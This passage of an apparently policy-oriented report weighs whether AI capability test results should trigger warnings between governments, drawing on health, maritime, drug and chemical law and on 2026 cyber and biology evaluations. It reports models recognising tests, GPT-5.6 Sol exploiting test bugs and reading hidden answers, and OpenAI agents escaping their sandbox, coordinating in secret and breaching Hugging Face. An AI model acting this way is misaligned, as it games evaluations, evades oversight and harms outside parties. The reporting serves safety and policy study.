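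The regulations have a lighter procedure for unclear events. Under Article 8, a state that lacks the information to complete the instrument "should" keep WHO advised and consult it on what to do, and it can ask WHO to help assess the evidence. The wording was "may" until the 2024 amendments took effect, in September 2025 for most states. Unless the reporting state agrees, WHO may not share the information generally until, for example, it confirms international spread or its Director-General declares an emergency. A state can therefore get expert help interpreting an unclear finding without immediately alarming other governments.

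The consultation would suit an AI laboratory finding that nobody has yet repeated. But it depends on a neutral intermediary, and the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 has none. Anything an American official says on it goes straight to the Chinese government. WHO can also act on rumours. When it hears of an outbreak from a source other than the state concerned, it asks that state to verify the report, and the state must send an initial reply within 24 hours. No AI rule gives a government the right to ask another whether a reported test result is true.

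#### Do officials apply the questions consistently?

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested the instrument in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, published in WHO's *Bulletin* in 2011. They sent short descriptions of ten fictitious events to the 193 national offices responsible for notifications, and 142 (74 per cent) answered between November 2009 and January 2010. For each event, the officials answered the four questions and decided whether their country would have to notify WHO. Seven international experts judged the same events, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of the experts agreed on it.

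The typical office correctly identified four of the five events that the expert panel considered notifiable, but only two of the four that the panel thought did not need a notice. Officials were closely divided on those four, with between 54 and 60 per cent choosing the more popular answer. The panel could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals.

Officials agreed when the stakes were obvious, as with heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water. They disagreed when they had to decide how much counted as a lot, as with a moderate rise in dengue fever. They disagreed most on the question about international spread, which accounted for five of the ten occasions when fewer than 60 per cent gave the same answer.

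Nearly two-thirds of the offices also ignored the two-yeses requirement at least once. This seems to have helped, because if every office had always followed it, the typical one would have cleared only one of the four false alarms. Offices in higher-income countries and those that used the instrument more often agreed more closely with the experts, but these two factors explained only 15 per cent of the variation.

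The numbers make real practice look better than it is. Respondents knew they were being studied, and Haustein and colleagues suspect that over-reporting seemed more respectable to them than staying silent. Reporting in the exercise also put no country's exports at risk. WHO paid for the study and employed two of its five authors, but Haustein and colleagues still cite a WHO audit finding that the national offices were "not yet a major source of early information". They attribute this mainly to obstacles inside countries, such as weak surveillance or politics, and not to the annex.

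Results for emerging infections are similar. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, the instrument identified 95.6 per cent of the events that warranted notification, but only 35.5 per cent of the events it flagged warranted it. Both studies consider this tolerable while notifications are few. WHO can handle needless notifications because it receives them in confidence and has staff to sort them. A needless warning from Washington to Beijing about a model's abilities would do more harm, since Beijing might take it for a boast or a threat.

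If trained officials split evenly over dengue, an AI version of these questions would produce no more agreement without worked examples. The question "Is there a significant risk of international spread?" would hardly distinguish between AI findings, because almost any capable model can be used across borders.

#### An "always notify" list for AI

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried them on ten documented incidents and constructed variations of them. The third criterion borrows from the health regulations' list of four diseases. An incident goes straight to escalation, even without confirmed harm, if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken its weights, or if its developer has lost control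 of it. Gomez and colleagues argue that acting before harm is justified when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the warning sign and the damage.

This proposal still does not treat a laboratory finding as a trigger. Gomez and colleagues accept that safety tests may identify such risks before release, but they consider escalation at the point when someone observes the risks in real use. This matches the original list, where a case of smallpox means an infected person and not a worrying experiment.

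The diseases were also listed because of harm they had already done. The annex describes the second group as having "demonstrated the ability to cause serious public health impact", and the harm caused by smallpox was well known. A list of AI capabilities would have to rest on forecasts, at least at first. Epidemiologists can count cases, sequence a virus and estimate how many people each patient infects. Testers can count how often a model succeeds, but they cannot work out from that how many people will be harmed.

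### A danger already in place

The oldest authority for a duty to warn before harm is *Corfu Channel*, a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Corfu and the mainland, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it concluded that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge, because Albania kept a close watch on the strait. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn shipping in general and the approaching destroyers in particular, and later ordered it to pay Britain about £844,000.

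Albania had signed no treaty on the point that the Court could enforce, so the judges relied on general principles: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and each state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states. They reasoned that even if the mines had been laid only the night before, when a notice to all shipping might have been impossible, Albania could still have warned the ships it saw coming. Its duty to warn began when it knew of the mines, and the time available limited only what it had to do.

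This is a kind of finding trigger, and it applies whether or not a state has joined a convention. It fits a case where a government knows that an AI agent from one of its companies is loose in foreign networks but has done no damage yet. It fits an unreleased model poorly. The mines lay in the ships' path and could explode without any further decision, while a model on a guarded server harms no one until somebody releases it, steals it or loses control of it. Britain also knew where the danger was as soon as it swept the channel, and a warning that names a strait is far more useful than one that names only "networks with weak defences".

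The Court also held that control over territory does not by itself prove that a state knew what was happening there. A government that never asks its AI companies for test results could claim ignorance more plausibly than Albania could. A duty to warn based only on knowledge therefore gives governments a reason not to ask.

### A risk found by assessment

In 2001 the International Law Commission, the expert body that drafts and codifies law for the United Nations, tried to close that gap with 19 articles on preventing harm across borders. The Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) explains that the duty to prevent harm includes finding out which activities carry a risk, and that this obligation continues over time. Under the commentary, risk depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known,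 so officials who underestimated a danger have no excuse. The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on them as special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only "took note" of them.

The United Nations' *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) treats risks and emergencies separately. It requires a state to assess possible cross-border harm before authorising a hazardous activity. If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the state to notify the countries likely to be affected and send them the assessment with its technical basis. The state must then delay its decision for up to six months while they reply. They can insist on consultations but cannot veto the project. In an emergency, Article 17 requires the state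 to notify them "without delay and by the most expeditious means".

The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm treat a risk found in advance separately from an emergency. Applied to AI, a laboratory finding would fall under Article 8, which gives the notified state the evidence and time to study it, and a model's escape would fall under Article 17, which covers emergencies. The US-China channel, as officials have described it, resembles Article 17 but has no counterpart to Article 8. The Commission's threshold for risk combines probability with magnitude and includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", so a test that suggests a model could help someone make a pathogen might meet it even if misuse is unlikely.

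Other parts fit AI badly. Article 8 depends on a government's decision to authorise something, while the European and American rules described earlier require developers to report, not to seek permission. Six months is reasonable for a dam, but a developer may have replaced the model by then. States may also withhold information that is vital to national security or protects industrial secrets, and test results on hacking or weapons could often fall under both exceptions.

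The biggest obstacle is that the articles cover only harm through "physical consequences", a limit the Commission adopted mainly to keep out monetary and social policy. In its commentary's example of a weapons depot, the articles cover the risk that the stockpile explodes by accident but not the risk that someone uses the weapons in a war. By analogy, they would not cover a finding that criminals could misuse a model. The case for covering a finding that the model itself breaks out of its test environment would be stronger, if running software counts as a physical activity at all. The harm must also be measurable "by factual and objective standards", which is easier for a polluted river than for a forecast increase in cyberattacks.

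### Test results as triggers in American law

Regulators of drugs and chemicals have gone further than diplomats. Section 312.32 of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations requires a company testing an experimental drug on people to report results from animals or laboratory dishes that suggest a significant risk to humans exposed to the drug. Examples include signs that the drug causes mutations, birth defects or cancer, and serious organ damage at or near the dose patients will receive. The company must report such results even if somebody else ran the experiment.

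Once a company determines that a result qualifies, it has 15 calendar days to report it to the FDA. The deadline is seven days if a patient dies or comes close to dying from an unexpected reaction to the drug. The company also sends the report to every doctor taking part in the trials, so they learn of the danger at about the same time as the regulator. The rule has also led companies to send the FDA many reports of little use.

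Section 8(e) of the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act sets a similar rule for industrial chemicals. Anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical and obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately. In its guidance, the agency allows 30 days in most cases and requires companies to disregard a chemical's economic benefits when judging whether the risk is substantial. An animal study can be enough, even if no worker or customer has fallen ill. Some companies have nevertheless withheld such studies from the agency.

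These two rules are the closest existing models for a duty on AI developers, because a test result alone can trigger them. Small differences in their wording affect which results count. A precautionary classification would probably not trigger section 8(e), because failing to rule out a danger is different from having evidence of it. The FDA's word "suggest" sets a lower threshold, which a strong result on a stand-in task might meet.

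Both rules send reports to national regulators, not to other states. The FDA can stop a trial and the EPA can restrict a chemical on its own authority, but a foreign government that learns of a dangerous American model has no such power over it and can only strengthen its defences. Drug and chemical regulators also work with doses. The FDA can be less concerned about a drug that harms rats at 50 times the human dose than about one that harms them at twice that dose. AI evaluations have no equivalent of "at or near the expected human exposure", because no one knows how many people will try to misuse a model or how hard they will try.

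### What the warner can measure

The regimes differ in their triggers, but most of them share an ability to describe the hazard in units that the recipient can use:

| Danger | What the warner can measure | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear release | Amount and type of material, wind, distance | Decide who should shelter, and where |
| Outbreak | Cases, deaths, the pathogen's genome | Test, isolate and vaccinate |
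| Minefield | Position and extent | Keep ships away, then sweep |
| Drug or chemical | Harmful dose against expected dose | Stop a trial or limit exposure |
| AI capability | Success rate on stand-in tasks, under stated test conditions | Check defences, without knowing when or from whom an attack will come |

The measurements that older warning systems rely on are often poor at the start. In the first days of a new disease, nobody knows how deadly it is, which is why the health regulations cover events of unknown cause. Animal tests also predict human illness imperfectly. But further observation usually improves the estimate. Astronomers, for example, recalculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth each time they see it again. More testing of an AI model gives a better estimate of what it can do, but it does much less to show whether someone will use the model for harm, because that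 depends on people outside the laboratory.

### The ferret experiments

One laboratory finding did reach an international meeting before it had hurt anyone. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, were studying H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. To find out whether it could gain that ability, the teams worked with ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Fouchier's group altered a few of the virus's genes and passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, until it travelled through the air to animals in neighbouring cages. Kawaoka's group got a similar result with a hybrid that combined an H5 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu.

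Fouchier described his result at a scientific conference in Malta in September 2011. The papers went to the journals *Science* and *Nature*, and the American government, which had funded the work, referred them to its biosecurity advisers. In December the advisers recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The following month flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. WHO convened a small meeting of researchers, journal editors and officials in Geneva in February 2012. Most of them preferred publishing the papers in full after a delay to publishing them without the methods. In March the American advisers examined revised manuscripts and changed their minds, though their vote on Fouchier's paper was divided. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

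AI testers would recognise most of these problems. The experiment used ferrets because no one could ethically test the virus on people. It showed that the virus could become airborne, but not how likely that was outside the laboratory. Early descriptions also went further than the evidence. Fouchier told *Science* in November 2011 that his virus was probably among the most dangerous anyone could make, but the published paper reported that no ferret infected through the air had died. A government that acted on the interview would have prepared for something worse than the data supported.

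The content of the warning was dangerous, as the details of a new hacking technique can be. The mutations that would help a laboratory in Indonesia watch for the virus in wild birds would also help someone build it. The biologists had an advantage, though, because a short list of mutations is useful to anyone who monitors flu, while a success rate from an AI evaluation gives defenders much less to look for.

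No rule required anyone to report the experiments to WHO. They reached WHO about five months after the Malta conference, through a conference talk, two journals and a funder with its own advisers. The health regulations can cover "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so a Dutch official could have argued that the new virus qualified, but the regulations' annex gave no example of a virus created on purpose in a secure laboratory. If a technician in Rotterdam had caught the new virus, the Netherlands would have had to assess the case within 48 hours and notify WHO within another 24.

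## How well does a test result predict real danger?

In the H5N1 experiments, ferrets stood in for people, and officials had to guess how well the results would apply to humans. AI testers also rely on stand-ins, so a government that receives a laboratory finding needs to know roughly how often such findings are wrong. A false alarm is a test result that suggests a danger that does not exist, usually because the test was easier than the real task. A missed danger is a reassuring result for a model that can in fact do serious harm, usually because the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities.

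### Biology on paper and at the bench

Much of the evidence on biological danger comes from written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which consist of questions about laboratory knowledge and short on-screen tasks. Leading models beat human experts on tests of this kind, but their scores may not show how much they would help an amateur make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined this by putting amateurs in a real laboratory.

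Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The participants had no protocol and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

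The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest gain, but the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of more than two and a half times.

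The participants' chat logs help explain the gap between the written scores and the laboratory results. Novices can't recognize a model's wrong answers the way experts often can. When participants asked for help with assembling DNA, the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and the AI group requested the correct materials about as often as the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

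The trial is still weaker evidence of a false alarm than its headline numbers make it seem. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 per cent respectively. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the work and had one representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

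Suppose that in mid-2025 one government had told another that AI could now help amateurs make viruses. The trial gives that claim little support. The government's mistake would have been to infer the danger from test scores. It could truthfully have said that AI models now outscored virologists on written tests, and let the recipient judge the danger. A physical trial is a good way to check that inference, but it is slow. Participants finished in August 2025 and the paper is dated February 2026, so a government that insisted on this standard of proof would have waited about half a year after the trial ended for results on models that developers had since improved on.

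### How testers miss a danger

A tester can miss an ability by stopping too early. On its shorter hacking tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) acknowledges that this limit, together with the simple software AISI uses to run the models, understates what they can do. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit.

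A reassuring result can also go out of date within weeks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on the kind of systems that run industrial machinery. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the part involving ordinary office computers. A month later AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved later in its development) had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A foreign ministry reassured by the April result would have been wrong by May, with no new product launch to alert it.

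A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It might then hide what it can do, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the environment in which METR was testing it. METR does not report that Sol held back any ability, so the finding is stronger evidence that the problem could arise than that it has arisen.

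Because Sol cheated openly and OpenAI had caught it concealing misbehaviour, METR reasoned that OpenAI could probably catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that behaved much better, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testing before release cannot show whether this has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems. The better a model is at recognising tests, the less a clean result on behaviour is worth to a government receiving a warning, though a success on a test of ability remains useful evidence.

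#### Three answers from one test

Sol's cheating also spoiled a measurement of its ability. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with those attempts, and the answer depended almost entirely on the decision:

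| METR's treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The lowest would make Sol an ordinary strong model, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, while the highest would put it far ahead of every other model. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That judgement is probably right, but it depends more than is ideal on the developer's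 own numbers, and OpenAI had the legal right to review the report before METR published it.

If a state had to warn its neighbours about any model with a horizon above 40 hours, whether it had to warn them about Sol would depend on the scoring rule. Counting the cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well the model writes software, but less sense for judging the risk of break-ins, because finding a bug in the test environment and using it to read hidden files is a small break-in. A useful warning would have to include the scoring rule along with the score.

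### The 32-step attack

Cyber tests predict real danger better than biology tests do, mainly because they more closely resemble the real task. A simulated network runs the same software as a real one, while a written question about cell culture has very little in common with keeping cells alive.

AISI's simulation The Last Ones is the best-known of these tests. The model starts inside a small company network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. Its 32 steps include scouting the network, stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and figuring out how unfamiliar programs work. Scorers group the steps into nine milestones so that a model gets credit for partial progress (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

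Claude Mythos Preview completed three of its ten attempts in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, the newer checkpoint of Mythos completed 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos were equally able, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The exact rate hardly matters for a warning, though, because an attacker who can run the model ten times needs only one success.

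Test conditions matter more than sample size. The Last Ones had no security staff or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

#### A harder network

AISI then built a network with better defences, called Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, all tested with their cyber safeguards off. AISI planted no way into the network, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity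 simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the token limit on AISI's shorter tasks.

The result overstates the danger in some respects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats in AISI's technical report: nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, and the network had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a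 model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

In other respects the result probably understates the danger. AISI called it "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), and the test did not measure what a skilled person working with the model could do.

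AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In the biology trial, the specialists expected AI to help far more than it did. Experts have thus been badly wrong in both directions, which is a reason to distrust a rule that lets them discount a test result because it seems implausible. It is also a reason not to assume that findings about hacking apply to viruses.

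### What happened on real networks

In the summer of 2026 a programmer published ARTEX, a free tool that connects an AI model to hacking software and lets the model run attacks largely on its own. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had been using it around the world since at least August, and that some had gained privileged access less than three hours after picking a target. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to take personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

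In these attacks, as in The Last Ones, an AI system chains known techniques together and does best against neglected systems, such as old services and supplier portals. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* summarises the NCSC's view that the wave of AI-assisted attacks since September exploited old weaknesses that ordinary attackers could already have used, but that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. On this evidence, AISI's narrow claim about weakly defended networks was a good forecast.

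The Last Ones doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, which seemed to make the test too easy but looks like a less serious flaw in hindsight. ARTEX is also noisy and may trigger alerts, but it moves so fast that defenders have little time to act on them. This doesn't show that an AI would get past a well-staffed security team, which remains the biggest untested question.

The test was a poor guide to which model attackers would use. AISI had tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected customers. According to the FBI, most of the ARTEX users whose systems it analysed ran cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek's Flash family, partly because these did not visibly refuse requests framed as security testing. A warning in April that named Mythos would have directed attention to the wrong model. AISI's April report also advised installing security updates, controlling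 access and keeping logs, and this advice applied whichever model the attacker used.

Governments were among the victims that autumn. WPXI's *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) describes attacks in Canada, on the European Commission and on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Investigators reportedly found ARTEX in the Commission case, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). The evidence is weaker in the other two cases, since Canada has not named the attackers or connected its case to the others, and the British government has not said which tools it thinks the attackers used.

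### How much warning did the findings give?

If AISI's April result counts as the finding, the lead time depends on which later event counts as comparable:

| Possible comparable event | When it happened | Gap after the April finding | Why the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Late 2025 | None: the event came first | Attackers used a model that was already on public sale |
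| First known ARTEX attacks | August 2026 | About four months | Mostly cheap DeepSeek models |
| Attack on the European Commission | Detected 22 October 2026 | About six months | Reports point to ARTEX, and nobody has named the model |
| Attack on Britain's pensions department | Late November 2026 | Over seven months | The government has not identified the tools |

How much notice findings appear to give depends on the cases chosen. ARTEX suggests that they give months of notice, while GTG-1002 suggests that they come too late. Adding the tests in which agents attacked real targets, like the one behind AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), would give a gap of about three months. ARTEX's starting date is also uncertain, since Infosecurity Magazine puts its release in July, while Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks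 at 'machine speed'* (2026) puts it in August. Attacks also begin before anyone detects them, so the true gaps are probably shorter than the ones in the table.

A test result can also prompt defensive work that prevents the harm it predicted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. If that work fixed vulnerabilities that attackers would have used, the finding was useful but will look exaggerated. Epoch AI also reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but much weaker evidence about the danger over a year or two, because attackers need time to build tools around a model and the public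 versions had safeguards.

Estimating how often alarming test results precede real danger requires counting the results that no incident followed. Nobody can do that, because companies keep many test results private. The number of known cases is also small, however they are counted. Even four out of four alarming findings preceding a comparable event would not rule out a much lower true rate, since a rate of only 40 per cent would produce such a run about once in 40 tries. The cases of 2026 show that a finding can come months before an attack of the same general kind, but not what share of findings are followed by one.

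### What one positive result is worth

Even without a track record, an official can work out how much a positive test should change their estimate of the danger. Nobody knows the real error rates of dangerous capability evaluations, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, so the probability of danger before any test, called the prior, is 10 per cent. Suppose also that the test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

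| | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 900 | (10 per cent of all models) |
| Positive on one test | 80 | 90 | 80 of 170, about 47 per cent |
| Positive on a second, independent test | 64 | 9 | 64 of 73, about 88 per cent |

One positive test raises the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 47, so the alarm is still slightly more likely to be false than real. That is better than the record under the health regulations, where only about a third of the emerging-infection events that the instrument flagged warranted notification. A second independent positive raises the probability to about 88 per cent. If the first test is negative, the probability falls from 10 per cent to about 2 (20 dangerous models among 830 that pass), but only if the testers got the model to perform at its best.

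The general formula, with *p* for the prior, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). In this example, reducing false positives would help more than increasing sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the 47 per cent only to 53, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 64.

The probability of danger after a positive test depends most on officials' estimate before it. If they start at 50 per cent for a new model, one positive test raises their estimate to 89 per cent. If they start at 1 per cent, the same test raises it to about 7 per cent. After Zero Energy and ARTEX, 10 per cent looks too low as a starting estimate that a new leading model has dangerous hacking ability, and one positive result from a good test might be enough to justify a warning. The starting estimate is much harder to set for the danger of amateurs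 making viruses, and a single written test should change a government's estimate less, because the Boston trial suggests that such tests exaggerate the danger.

The jump from 47 to 88 per cent depends on the second test being independent, meaning that its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A developer that repeats its own test rarely achieves this, because the same staff use the same tasks, the same scoring rule and the same idea of how an attacker would work. Repetition only reduces errors due to chance. If the written questions are easier than laboratory work, they will be just as easy the second time.

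Suppose that half of the 90 false alarms in the example come from a flaw built into the test and recur every time, while the rest recur one time in ten. About 50 harmless models would then fail the second test along with the 64 dangerous ones, and the probability of danger would rise to only 56 per cent. If the flaw explained every false alarm, the second test would add no evidence of danger.

Testing by an outside organisation helps, but only partly. METR ran its own tests of Sol, but OpenAI supplied the access, a guide to setting up the model and some of the scores that METR relied on. AISI's two main results come from The Last Ones and Zero Energy, neither of which had a security team that fought back. A model's success on both is therefore strong evidence that it can attack an unwatched network, but hardly any evidence that it can attack a watched one. AISI plans to run the next version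 of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one of them outside the network, which would test whether models can get in without relying on the router. Adding a live security team would be more informative still, because a model could pass both existing tests and then fail against one.

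## What if the test itself causes the incident?

A test can cause harm as well as give a wrong answer. On several occasions in 2026, models under test broke into other people's computers, turning developers' laboratory exercises into real cyberattacks.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's server clusters. They got from a single worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

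OpenAI was testing its own agents on ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment it had built to keep them off the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but with fewer safeguards than the public version.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack, which no human directed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

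| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the evaluation; the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and switch it off |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
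| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
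| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

From 16 to 20 July the victim knew about the attack but not its source, and the developer did not realise that its own records would explain it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent system. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* adds that the company had not identified the model behind it. If the victim had been a Chinese company, officials in Beijing would have faced a sophisticated attack of unknown origin during those days. A harm trigger would have let the victim's government raise the alarm on 16 July, but only the developer's side could have identified the attacker as a runaway test.

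OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own network, and that set off the alert on 19 July, not the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have traced the attack anyway, since its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

The earlier rows of the table are more troubling. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response, with hindsight. It says the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen agents using it in May.

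Almost everything known about who noticed what, and when, comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal start of the review period as 26 June, but they read almost no records from before 7 July, and OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their review. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though they write that a note marks any redaction important to their conclusions.

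OpenAI's first public explanation, published on 21 July, also needed correcting. It said that the models had gone to Hugging Face to get the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already found a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would disqualify them for cheating. A government that received OpenAI's first account would have known what happened but been partly wrong about the reason, which matters if it is trying to predict what the models might do next.

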